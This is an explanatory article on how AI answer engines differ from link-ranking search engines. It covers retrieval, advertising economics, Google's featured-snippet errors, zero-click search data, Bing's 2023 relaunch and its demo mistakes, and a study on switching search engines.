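# Answer engines and search engines: how conversational question answering is changing web search

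## How link-ranking search and answer engines work, and how each is paid for

A search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, answers a query with a ranked list of links to web pages. An answer engine answers a query with text it writes, usually citing pages, and may accept follow-up questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini all work this way when people ask them for information. For about 25 years, people searched the web mostly with search engines. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the search companies began adding generated answers to their results, and Google now offers links and answers side by side.

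Some expect direct answers to become a default way of searching. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, forecasts this but allows that link search will survive. Others expect factual errors and people's limited trust in machine-written text to keep answers from displacing ranked links. Judging either forecast requires some knowledge of how the two systems work and who earns money from them.

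The most important difference between search engines and answer engines is how much reading they leave to the user. A search engine estimates which pages are relevant. As Communications of the ACM describes it, users must then sift the results, visit the sites and put the information together themselves. An answer engine selects the pages, extracts what bears on the question, reconciles or ignores their disagreements, and gives a conclusion. Users can still open the pages, but they no longer have to. Carugati (2023), in *Antitrust issues raised by answer engines*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, considers this a large saving of effort for users, provided the answer is accurate.

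### One question, two systems

Suppose someone with a headache wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen, in the United States) together.

A search engine does most of its work before the question arrives. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. The first is crawling, in which automated programs download pages from the web. There is no central registry of web pages, so the crawler finds new ones mainly by following links from pages it already has, and sometimes from lists that site owners submit. The second is indexing, in which Google analyses each page and may store what it finds in the index, the searchable copy of the web that results come from. Google also groups near-duplicate pages, such as fifty pharmacies' copies of the same ibuprofen leaflet, and picks one page to represent each group.

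The last stage begins when the person types the question. The engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by estimated quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's language, location and device. Google does not accept payment to rank a page higher. A link that appears because of its ranking, rather than because an advertiser paid for it, is called an organic result.

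The person with the headache gets a list of links, perhaps to a national health service page, a drug-information site, a pharmacy chain and a forum thread, each with a title and a short extract, or snippet. They decide which pages to read and trust. They may learn from the health service page that most adults can combine the two drugs, then open another page because they also take tablets for blood pressure. They may skip the forum thread because its poster is anonymous.

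An answer engine is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can answer from its training alone, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies opinion in the government's monopoly case against Google, explained why this is often not good enough. The training data stops at some date, so it doesn't cover later events, and even within that data the model handles well-known facts better than obscure ones.

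The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, also called grounding, in which the system fetches relevant documents first and the language model writes its answer from them. The system may split one question into several searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for herbicides, weeding without chemicals and ways to prevent weeds. For the headache, the system might look up interactions between the two drugs, the maximum dose of each, and who should avoid ibuprofen. The model might then write, in a paragraph or two, that most adults can take both, within the dose on each packet, but that someone with a stomach ulcer should ask a pharmacist first. Links in or beside the text lead to the cited pages. If the person goes on to ask "what about my six-year-old?", the system uses the earlier exchange as context.

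The software may have used the anonymous forum thread or left it out, and the person will not know which unless they study the citations.

Answer engines and link-ranking search engines overlap, because an answer engine's retrieval step is itself a search. Carugati argues that answer engines need search technology to supply relevant and current references, and gives the example of Microsoft, which combined OpenAI's models with its own search results. Google's generated answers also draw on its ordinary index and ranking systems. Google can cite a page in these answers only if it has indexed the page and can show it with a snippet.

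Google's own results also combine search and answers. An AI Overview is a generated summary that Google shows on its ordinary results page. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, it appears only when Google's systems determine that it adds something to the links. AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface, where a generated answer replaces the list of links. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a later Bruegel working paper, describes search companies switching between search and answer on the same page, depending on the query. A person who types the headache question into Google may therefore get links, a generated answer or both without having chosen, so the terms "search engine" and "answer engine" describe the results better than they describe the company.

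### Which queries a written answer can finish

People search the web for different reasons, and a paragraph of text is a poor response to some searches. The usual classification comes from Broder's 2002 paper *A taxonomy of web search*, which grew out of work at the early search engine AltaVista and sorts queries by intent into navigational, informational and transactional.

A navigational query is a search for one particular site. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the bus company's website, and usually only one result is right. *User query needs*, a section of a Stanford textbook on information retrieval, gives the example of a user looking for the airline Lufthansa, who expects its home page as the first result and has no interest in other documents about the airline. A written answer adds nothing here because the user wants the link.

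An informational query, such as the headache question, seeks information that the user assumes is on one or more web pages. According to the textbook, no single page usually covers everything about a broad topic, so people try to assemble what they need from several. An answer engine does this assembly for them, and informational queries are where a written answer can most fully replace a visit to a page. But Broder found that some people want a good collection of links on a subject, and someone looking for a particular critic's view of a film presumably wants to read the critic.

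With a transactional query, the user wants to do something on the web, such as buy shoes, download a file or book a room. A written answer can compare the shoes, but the purchase has to happen on a site that sells them. Software agents have begun to carry out some of these tasks on a person's behalf. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Ryen White of Microsoft Research said he expects answer engines to develop into "action engines" that perform all or part of a task. Google already advises site owners on preparing their pages for agents that book reservations or compare products.

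Local queries are searches for something near the searcher, and they can fall into any of Broder's classes. Google gives the example of "bicycle repair shops", which brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. A written answer can name a shop and give its opening hours if the engine has current data, and Google's generated answers can include details that businesses supply directly to Google.

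An engine has to classify each query it receives. Broder listed "Don Knuth" as a probable navigational query, aimed at the computer scientist's home page, but warned that nobody can infer intent from the words with any certainty. Someone who types that name today may want a two-sentence biography. An engine that misclassifies the query returns a paragraph when the user wanted a website, or the reverse.

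### Content for visits, and advertisements by auction

Link search depends on an exchange between publishers and search engines, usually without a written contract. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) uses "publisher" for anyone who puts content on the web. Publishers let the search engine's crawler copy their pages, and the engine shows links to those pages. Some people click the links, and their visits are called referral traffic.

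Agarwal and Sen, who research how generated answers affect publishers, write that a visit can bring a publisher advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about readers, name recognition, and a relationship with the reader that may last beyond one page. A health site can pay a pharmacist to write about combining painkillers because enough people will visit to read the article. The search engine gets a large, constantly renewed stock of pages that it did not have to write.

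The engine earns its own money from advertisers. Each time someone searches, Google runs an auction for the advertising space on the results page, with separate auctions for different positions. For a search such as "pharmacy delivery", Google's advertising system first finds all the advertisements whose keywords match. It then discards ineligible ones, such as those that target another country. The rest compete on a score called Ad Rank, and an advertisement that scores too low does not appear, even if space is free.

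Ad Rank depends partly on the advertiser's bid, which is the most it will pay for one click. Google notes that the actual price is often lower. The score also depends on the quality of the advertisement and the page it links to, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, and the context of the search, including the person's location, their device and the time. A pharmacy with a relevant advertisement and a clear ordering page can therefore appear above a rival that bid more. Ad Rank does not change the order of the organic results.

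Under this kind of bidding, the advertiser pays for a click, so an advertisement that people see but don't click earns the search engine nothing. The value of a query also depends heavily on its kind. A query that reveals an intent to buy is suitable for advertising, and Broder thought that transactional queries were probably the easiest to make money from. The headache question may attract no advertisements. A search engine answers it for free, as part of a service that people will come back to when they want to buy something. The health site, however, may depend on the visits that such questions bring.

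Most of the exchange stays the same when the engine answers directly. The crawler still collects the health site's page, the index still holds it, and the answer may draw on it. The engine can also still sell advertising. Silverchair's *Google's AI Mode* (2025), a paper from a company that sells publishing technology, reports that advertisements now run in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. But the reader no longer needs to visit the site. Although the citation links to the publisher, a person who has already learned that the two drugs are safe together has little reason to follow it.

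Generated answers can also reduce the engine's income. The later Bruegel paper warns that they draw attention away from advertising as well as from original content, and an advertisement priced by the click earns money only if people click on it. On informational questions, the publisher loses first, because the engine often earned nothing from them anyway. The engine's income is at risk on shopping questions, where an answer may settle what to buy before the shopper has clicked on an advertisement. This is why revenue per query matters so much to Google's plans for AI Mode.

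Companies without an established search advertising business need other revenue, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT subscriptions. Each answer also costs them more to produce than a plain list of links because, as Carugati points out, the language model uses computing power every time it writes. Some also pay publishers directly. Communications of the ACM lists licensing agreements between OpenAI and the Associated Press, the Financial Times and The Atlantic, among others. Agarwal and Sen doubt that such payments fully make up for lost visits. A payment can replace some lost advertising revenue, but it does not turn a casual reader into a subscriber, and small publishers have little power to negotiate a fee.

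A publisher that disliked the new terms could not easily refuse them, because the same Google crawler gathers pages for both the links and the generated answers. A publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews by forbidding snippets, but its ordinary links would then lose the descriptive text that helps people decide whether to click. In June 2026 Google began testing a separate switch with some website owners in the UK, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The switch removes a site from the generated answers without affecting its ordinary ranking. Sites are still included by default, and PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reported that only a subset of owners had the control by August.

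### False answers and ungrounded answers

An answer engine produces claims of its own, while a ranked list contains very few, though it can link to pages that are wrong. An answer engine's claims can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. An answer engine would be hallucinating if it told the person with the headache that ibuprofen and paracetamol are two brand names for the same drug. The US District Court for the District of Columbia heard hallucinations described as facts that are "maybe probable to be true but not actually true". They are hard to spot because the model produces likely sentences, which read well whether or not they are correct.

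An answer is ungrounded if the pages it cites do not fully support it. For example, the engine might correctly state that most adults can take the two drugs together but cite a page that only lists the side effects of paracetamol. The citation is worthless because the page has no information about combining the drugs.

Writers do not always distinguish between these two faults. Carugati, for example, defines hallucinations as "nonsensical or unfaithful" answers, which covers some of both. The distinction matters because fixing one does not fix the other. An answer can match its cited page word for word and still be false if the page is wrong or ten years out of date. Retrieval gives the model better material to write from, but it can also pass on errors in that material.

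Readers also have to check for these errors differently. They can catch an ungrounded answer by comparing it with the cited page, but to catch a false one they need a reliable source, which may not be among those cited. The Competition and Markets Authority says clear attribution matters to consumers partly because it helps them test generated content. A reader who opens the cited page to do this loses some of the time the answer saved, but gives the publisher a visit it would otherwise have lost.

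## Google's featured snippets: direct answers before language models

Companies were answering questions on the web long before ChatGPT. Ask Jeeves, which opened in April 1997, invited people to put questions in plain English to a cartoon butler. The site relied on a huge database of questions that human editors had matched to web pages, according to Search Engine Watch's *Happy Birthday, Ask Jeeves!* (2003). Ariadne's *Search Engines* explains that the software compared a user's words with the stored questions and offered the closest ones. Picking one led to the pages the editors had chosen, which the user still had to read. Editing by hand scaled badly, and some answers became less relevant once the database held millions of questions. The company also began selling sponsorship of certain questions. It bought a search engine, Teoma, and gradually turned into one itself. Years before Google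 did the same, the company developed a way of pulling answers out of ordinary web pages, which CreativePro's *Ask Jeeves Introduces Zoom and Web Answers* describes. None of this won it many users from Google. By 2010 the company, now called Ask.com, had a market share in the low single digits, and PhocusWire's *Barry Diller* quoted its owner as saying "you can't compete head on with Google". That November it gave up its own index and laid off about 130 engineers, Liedtke (2010) reported in *Ask.com laying off 130 workers in search retreat*. The site closed on May 1, 2026, according to IAC's *A Farewell to Ask.com* (2026).

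Wolfram Alpha, which the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram launched in May 2009, calculated its answers. Wolfram (2009), in *Wolfram|Alpha Is Coming!*, argued that search engines can only answer the exact questions that someone has asked before. His system used tables of data that a staff of more than 150 had cleaned and labelled, so it could divide the GDP of France by that of Italy or turn a cornbread recipe into a nutrition label. It had no information beyond what the staff had entered. MIT Technology Review's *Search Me* (2009) found that it largely lacked information on history, politics, literature, sport and pop culture. Its results also depended on wording, and it gave a date for "Isaac Newton birth" but failed on "Isaac Newton born". Search Engine Land's *Impressive*, written just before the launch, predicted that it would not replace Google, partly because most people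 never go directly to a specialist search tool, however good it is.

Google did not have this problem. It could put answers on a results page that people were already using.

### A fact from a database, a passage from a page

Google took its first large step toward direct answers in 2012, when it launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of things and their relationships. It supplies the knowledge panel, the box of facts that appears beside or above the links when someone searches for a person, place or object. According to Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, the database held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts and relationships, from sources that included Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, a public database. The entry for Marie Curie, for example, holds her dates of birth and death and links to the entries for her husband and two children.

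To fill a panel, the software first has to identify what the user means, since "Taj Mahal" might be the monument, the musician or a casino. It then has to choose a few facts to show, and Google based this choice on past searches. Searchers wanted to know which books Charles Dickens wrote, but they cared more about Frank Lloyd Wright's buildings than about the books Wright wrote. The panel could therefore answer some questions before users asked them. Google reported that its panel for Tom Cruise answered 37 percent of the next queries people made about him.

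A database of this kind only covers facts that fit into fields, such as dates, heights and spouses, and not how to bake a cake or why the sky is blue. Google introduced featured snippets in January 2014 to answer such questions. A featured snippet appears in a box at the top of the results, with the extract before the link instead of after it. Google shows one when its systems determine that a passage on a relevant web page can answer the question, and nobody checks the passage first. The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news* (2017) reported that the Knowledge Graph's facts were very reliable, but that snippets came automatically from whatever pages ranked highly and were growing faster in number.

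Neither method generates text, since a knowledge panel displays stored facts and a featured snippet displays a publisher's own sentences. A snippet therefore cannot invent a claim as a language model can, but a true passage can still be the wrong answer to a question. For some time, anyone who asked Google how the Romans told the time at night got a snippet about sundials. In its 2018 account of the feature, Google explained that the passage really answered the question "How did Romans tell time?" and that its systems had not been confident enough to show anything more specific. Google had copied the passage correctly, but the same page contradicted the answer further on, where it said that the Romans used water clocks at night.

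Extraction also cannot reconcile sources that disagree. Google admitted that the queries "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced opposite snippets, because its systems sometimes favoured the page whose argument matched the wording of the question. A good answer would have weighed both pages, but Google proposed showing more than one snippet.

### Presidents in the Klan

The worst failures came from false passages. Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely, but a second student looked it up on a phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had been Klansmen, repeating the answer in a box at the top of Google's results. The Outline traced the passage to a Nigerian news site, which had taken it from iloveblackpeople.net.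 That site cited only a Christian nationalist writer and the Klan's own website.

By then, Google had been making such errors for years. Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem*, a March 2017 critique by the site's founder, Danny Sullivan, collected examples going back three years. Google had told people that Barack Obama was planning a coup, and had given a creationist explanation of what happened to the dinosaurs. In 2014 it had named Obama King of the United States. When Search Engine Land published a report about that mistake, Google's software began using the report as its source for the same claim, and was still doing so in 2017.

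Sullivan did not think many of these cases were deliberate manipulation. Google said it had given too little weight to a page's authority when the query was rare or fringe. The shortage of reputable pages on such topics may also have contributed. Few reputable sites publish a page on whether Obama is planning a coup, so the page that best matches the question is likely to be one claiming that he is. Google relied partly on users to report bad snippets through a feedback link, but Sullivan pointed out that people who search for such things may be pleased with the answer, while those who would object never see it.

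In response, Google gave the people it pays to rate its results more detailed examples of hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories, and its systems stopped showing snippets for some queries that tend to bring up poor pages. Google also cited a 2017 test by the marketing agency Stone Temple, which found 97.4 percent of direct answers accurate. But Google handled over 5 billion queries a day, and Sullivan cited an estimate that about 15 percent of them produced a featured snippet. If 2.6 percent of those snippets were wrong, Google was giving almost 20 million wrong answers a day. This estimate is rough and may be low, because Stone Temple's test also included facts from the Knowledge Graph, which are more reliable.

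### One answer, read aloud

On a screen, users can at least see other results below a false snippet. When a BBC reporter searched for the supposed coup, the first link below the box led to an article debunking it. The reporter then asked Google Home, a speaker that answers spoken queries, the same question. It read out only the snippet, which said that Obama might be "in bed with the Communist Chinese". BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets* raised the concern that a pleasant, almost human voice would add to people's already high trust in Google. In a survey by the UK regulator Ofcom, 12- to 15-year-olds had ranked Google second only to the BBC as a source of true and accurate information.

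When asked the question about the coup, Amazon's rival speaker, the Echo, said it did not understand, Quartz reported. Sullivan explained that Amazon drew its answers from databases and vetted sources, so it made fewer mistakes than Google but could answer far fewer questions. Sullivan had once asked Google Home at an open fridge whether guinea pigs can eat grapes, and it had answered immediately. In 2009, Wolfram Alpha had taken the same approach as Amazon, and its users repeatedly found questions it could not answer.

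For this reason Sullivan doubted that Google would ever turn snippets off. He suggested keeping them for speech, where a list of ten links is useless, and dropping them from typed searches, where nobody needs one result raised above the rest. He also suggested that the smart speaker introduce its answers with "Here's our best guess". Google kept snippets for both spoken and typed searches. Sullivan left journalism that June and later joined Google. Search Engine Journal's *Fact Checking Google's Reintroduction to Featured Snippets* names him as the author of the company's 2018 defence of the feature.

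### Searches that end without a click

Publishers also complained that snippets reduced their traffic. Brian Warner ran CelebrityNetWorth, whose staff estimated the fortunes of famous people. In 2014 Google asked to use the site's data for free in the Knowledge Graph. Warner refused because he thought most people only wanted the number and would not visit the site once they had it. According to The Outline's *How Google eats a business whole* (2017), Google began showing featured snippets for all 25,000 celebrities in the site's database in February 2016. Snippets also appeared for a few invented entries that Warner had planted for friends. Between January 2016 and January 2017 the site's traffic fell by 65 percent, and Warner laid off half the staff. These figures come from one owner, but some of the traffic returned when Google later stopped showing snippets for lesser-known celebrities,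 which supports his view that the snippets caused the drop.

Google maintained that snippets bring traffic to the pages they quote, and noted that publishers trade tips on how to get one. The claim about traffic is plausible for a snippet about braiding hair, which may make people want to see the whole page, but a snippet that answers a question with a single figure, such as "$400 million," leaves them little reason to visit.

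Rand Fishkin, founder of the audience-research company SparkToro, estimated how many Google searches were zero-click, meaning that the user clicked nothing on the results page. The first estimates used data from Jumpshot, a subsidiary of the antivirus company Avast. Avast's software checks every address that a browser visits, so Jumpshot could see whether a Google search led to another site. In the first quarter of 2019, 48.96 percent of US searches ended without a click, according to Search Engine Land's *49% of all Google searches are no-click, study finds*. The figure rose to 50.3 percent in June 2019, in a sample that The Next Web's *Over 50% of Google searches result in no clicks, data shows* (2019) put at 40 million searches. Almost all the change since 2016 had come on phones, where small screens leave less room for links beneath an answer.

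Jumpshot then closed, and Fishkin turned to another data company, SimilarWeb. SparkToro's *In 2020, Two Thirds of Google Searches Ended Without a Click* gave a worldwide figure of 64.82 percent for 2020, and 77.22 percent on mobile devices. The worldwide figure is 14 points above Jumpshot's from a year earlier, but the two are not comparable, because Jumpshot's data covered only the United States and left out iPhones, while SimilarWeb's covered the world and included them. SimilarWeb's US figure for the last quarter of 2020 was 68.3 percent. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) gives 68.01 percent for early 2026, also from SimilarWeb data, and notes that its historical figures come from different panels of users. Differences of a few points between such estimates may therefore reflect differences between the panels rather than changes in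 how people search.

In March 2021, Google called the 2020 estimate misleading and gave several innocent reasons for a search to end without a click. If someone types "sneakers", looks at the results and then types "black sneakers", the first search counts as zero-click. Others check a restaurant's opening hours and drive there, ring the number on the page, or open an app. Many people only want the weather or a football score. Fishkin had already conceded most of this. SparkToro's 2019 definition counted searches that users abandoned in frustration or after an interruption, along with taps that opened a phone or map app. It left out answers read aloud by smart speakers, which would have raised the figure.

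These objections show that the zero-click share cannot measure how often a direct answer replaced a visit, but they do not show that such replacement was rare. Google also said that it had sent more traffic to websites every year since its founding, which does not contradict Fishkin. If the number of searches rises from 100 to 150 while the share with a click falls from 50 to 40 percent, websites receive 60 clicks instead of 50. Only Google had the data to separate searches for weather forecasts from those in which a website lost a visit, and its reply had given no percentage of its own. In *Rand Updates Metrics On Zero Click Study; Google, It's Now Your Turn* (2021), Search Engine Roundtable asked Google to publish a breakdown by type of query, or at least to say whether 65 percent was right.

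Whatever their effect on publishers, direct answers did Google no visible harm. On phones, the share of searches that led to a click on an advertisement nearly tripled between January 2016 and June 2019, according to SparkToro, even as the zero-click share rose. MIT Technology Review put Google's share of US searches at 64 percent in 2009, three years before the first knowledge panels. By 2020 it was over 87 percent in the United States and over 91 percent worldwide, according to SparkToro. The two US figures come from different measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and direct answers may not have caused it. But answers had spread across Google's results page for eight years without weakening its market position. People who found what they wanted in the box had not left Google, which could show them advertisements the next time they searched.

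## The new Bing of 2023 and the forecasts that search would shrink

On February 7, 2023, a little over two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft relaunched its search engine, Bing, with a language model from OpenAI, in which it was investing $10 billion. Microsoft hoped to win users from Google with generated answers. Bing had cost Microsoft billions of dollars and still handled only 3 percent of the world's searches, against Google's 93 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023).

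Microsoft (2023) estimated that people made 10 billion searches a day and that half of them went unanswered, but it did not explain how it arrived at that share. The company wrote that search was "great for finding a website" but often fell short on complex questions. One of its examples was whether an Ikea Klippan loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. There may be no web page about this, so the driver has to look up the measurements of the sofa and the car and compare them.

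Microsoft's solution was retrieval-augmented generation. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, explained that the OpenAI model supplied general knowledge and fluent language, but its training data apparently ended in 2021, so Bing's ordinary search supplied current pages. Thompson could therefore ask about LeBron James's basketball scoring record the day after James set it and get an answer with links to sources. On another occasion, Bing made up a paragraph and attributed it to Thompson. The answers appeared in a column beside the usual links, and a separate chat window took longer questions and follow-ups.

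### A point of share worth $2 billion

Microsoft explained the economics to investors the same day in its *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertisers had spent over half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40 percent of it on search. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows and search, calculated that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue to Microsoft. He admitted that the new Bing would cost more to run. People might see fewer advertisements, but Microsoft expected advertisers to pay more for each one because the system could better identify what the person was trying to do.

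An analyst from Morgan Stanley asked about the cost of answering queries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mentioned a couple of cents per query. At two cents each, 10 billion queries a day would cost $73 billion a year, roughly a third of what advertisers were spending on search. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that Microsoft was a very small player in search, so each new user would add to its profit even at the higher cost. She also said the cost would fall with scale.

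Google, by contrast, already had nearly all the users, so it would have to pay for most of those answers without gaining many new customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that the gross margin of search, meaning the share of revenue left after direct costs, would "drop forever". Microsoft had earned $11 billion from search the year before and could risk some of it. Nadella said Google would "have to defend it all", referring to the profit in search, according to The Irish Times. Altman made a similar point. Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google*, quoted him as saying that the owner of "a lethargic search monopoly" should not feel great about a challenge to the way search makes money.

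The threat to its business gave Google a reason to respond slowly, although Nadella expected it to release its own AI search products. Google also had other reasons to be careful, and a very public example of one soon followed.

### Wrong answers in both demonstrations

The release of ChatGPT had reportedly set off a "code red" at Google. On February 6, the day before Microsoft's event, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard (later renamed Gemini) and promised to release it within weeks. In a promotional video, a user asked Bard for interesting facts about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard said the telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004.

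Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell about 8 percent, a loss of roughly $100 billion in market value. Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) blamed both the mistake and a Google event that day that had failed to impress investors. According to Gordon's *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (2023), Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT because of such mistakes.

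Microsoft's demonstration had been worse, but this took about a week to become widely known. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive presenting it, had asked Bing for the main points of the latest earnings report from Gap, the clothing company, and a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the results against the companies' own documents. Bing gave Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9 percent when it was 3.9 percent, and forecast sales growth in the low double digits when Gap expected a decline. For Lululemon, it gave earnings of $1.65 a share instead of $2.00, and a gross margin that did not appear in the company's report, according to the copy of Brereton's analysis in the AI Incident Database.

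Retrieval had not prevented these errors, even though the report Bing was supposed to summarize contained the correct figures. CNN also found Bing citing sources that did not contain the information it attributed to them. Answer engines are prone to both factual errors and unsupported citations. People also had difficulty checking the answers. Brereton had criticized Bing for listing a short cord as a drawback of a handheld vacuum cleaner that he said was cordless. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the criticism, then apologized to Bing after learning that a corded version existed.

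### What happened to Bing's share

Bing ended 2023 with 3.4 percent of the world's searches, a gain of less than one point since the relaunch, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing*. That autumn, Nadella testified against Google in the government's monopoly case, and Oreskovic (2023) described Bing as "still a bit player". By the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023), Nadella was calling the earlier challenge to Google "exuberance".

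Bing's share of the search market kept growing, but slowly. It was 3.97 percent at the end of 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Search Engine Market Share Data Over The Year* (2025). *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) reports that Bing averaged 4.85 percent from January to September 2026, and Google 90.42 percent. Bing's share is higher in the United States, at 10.52 percent according to Search Engine Journal.

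All these figures come from the analytics company StatCounter, and they may understate how much people used the new Bing. StatCounter counts referrals, so it misses any question that Bing's chatbot answers without a click (Search Engine Land, 2024). Data from mobile apps looked better for Microsoft. Bing's monthly users in the United States more than doubled in a year, to 3.1 million in the second quarter of 2023, and reached 4.4 million by December. But Bing was recovering from a decline, as people had spent 33 percent less time on it in the month before the relaunch than a year earlier.

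Microsoft reported that its search and news advertising revenue, after subtracting payments to the partners that send it traffic, rose 16 percent in the quarter that ended in September 2025, so Bing's relaunch was not a commercial failure. But Bing has gained less than two percentage points of worldwide search share in more than three years, and some of that gain may be unrelated to its conversational answers.

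### Paying people to use Bing

Perhaps most people had tried Bing and preferred Google, were used to Google, or had never noticed that Bing had changed. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations with an experiment on American desktop users in the spring of 2024, a year after the relaunch.

They recruited 2,354 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them normally used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups:

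| Group | What the researchers did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | Almost no change |
| Active choice | Asked which engine they wanted as their default, and helped them set it | 1.2 percent switched to Bing |
| Paid switch | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | During the 14 days, Bing's share was 31, 64 and 74 percent respectively |
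| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 81 percent accepted, and Bing still had 46 percent of their searches two months later |

Hardly anyone in the active-choice group wanted to switch, even though the researchers had removed the trouble of switching. This seems to support Google's claim that people use its search engine because they like it. But 33 percent of those who took $10 to try Bing kept it when they had to make the same choice two weeks later, with no more money on offer. The main difference between the two groups was two weeks of experience with Bing. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

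People in the default-change group stayed with Bing for more mixed reasons. Of those still using it at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or thought switching was too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they have, and so use whatever their browser's default is.

Participants rated the two companies' AI chat as well as their overall quality, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Google users who agreed to switch for $10 initially rated AI chat at −0.34, although Bing had been offering OpenAI's technology for a year. After two weeks the rating had risen by 0.64, which put Bing slightly ahead. Their rating of overall quality rose from −1.43 to about −0.9, so on average they still preferred Google.

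The researchers also made Bing worse for some people by reversing the order of the links on each results page. These people rated Bing's links and overall quality lower than others did. The fall in Bing's share, 3.4 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. If people are this slow to leave a search engine with badly ordered links, they may also tolerate some errors in written answers, although a false answer can do more harm than a useful link at the bottom of the page.

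Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of the desktop market. It predicts that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still keep about three-quarters of the market. Bing would gain only 1.3 percentage points if people had to choose an engine when they installed Google Chrome. It would gain 39 points if it were the default on every browser, but many people would be stuck with an engine they liked less, a loss the researchers value at $73 per person per year.

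The sample was more educated and better paid than the US population, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. The experiment also left out phones. Still, it is good evidence that Bing's small share after 2023 did not mean people had rejected generated answers. Most Google users had not used Bing enough to have an informed opinion of its answers.

### Would answers become the default?

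The relaunch was a bet that people would come to prefer written answers for a large part of their searching. The simplest argument was that answers take less effort. Microsoft gave the example of someone who runs out of eggs while baking a cake and wants a substitute without reading several recipes. Ockenden expected the advantage to be greatest on phones because their screens are small. But an answer saves no effort on a navigational query, and featured snippets already answered many questions in one line. Microsoft itself estimated that half of all searches already succeeded.

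Longer questions are a better argument for answer engines, which can answer questions that no single page covers, such as whether the sofa fits into the car. The user can then add a condition ("what if I fold the back seats down?") without starting again. But combining sources also creates more opportunities for error. Microsoft was recommending the new Bing for tasks like the comparison of Gap and Lululemon, and an investor who checked every figure in that comparison would have saved no time.

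It is unclear how much people mind such errors. Nick Fox, a Google executive who helped create its search engine, was surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was in 2022, and by how readily people took to it anyway (Smith, 2026, *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*). Fox still insists that people care about accuracy, and surveys partly support him. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, found that 53 percent of US consumers distrusted AI search results or lacked confidence in them, and that 41 percent thought generated summaries made searching more frustrating. Gartner (2026) reported that only about a third considered chatbots as effective as search engines for learning something new. Each result comes from just 377 people, and people who say they distrust a tool may still use it every day.

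The experiment shows that habit and default placement strongly protect Google's position. They are usually given as reasons why links will survive, but they protect Google whatever it puts on the page. In 2023 they made it hard for Bing to attract people with answers. Once Google began giving answers itself, the same inattentive third of users would get them without choosing to.

The outcome then depended on whether Google would offer answers too. It had reason to hesitate, because answers cost more than links and threatened its advertising. This is a version of the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company cannot adopt a new product without undermining its old one. Smith thinks Google briefly seemed caught in it in 2023, but that the verdict was premature. In the first quarter of 2026 the company's revenue reached $110 billion, and that May it redesigned its search box to encourage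 longer questions. The cost of answers was also a problem for challengers, and Google had far more search income to cover it. According to Fox, Google was right not to rush, and Smith took this to mean that a company with Google's reputation had needed a competitor to go first and get people used to less reliable information. As a Google executive, Fox has an interest in believing this in hindsight, but it fits what Hennessy said at the time.

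### Gartner's 25 percent

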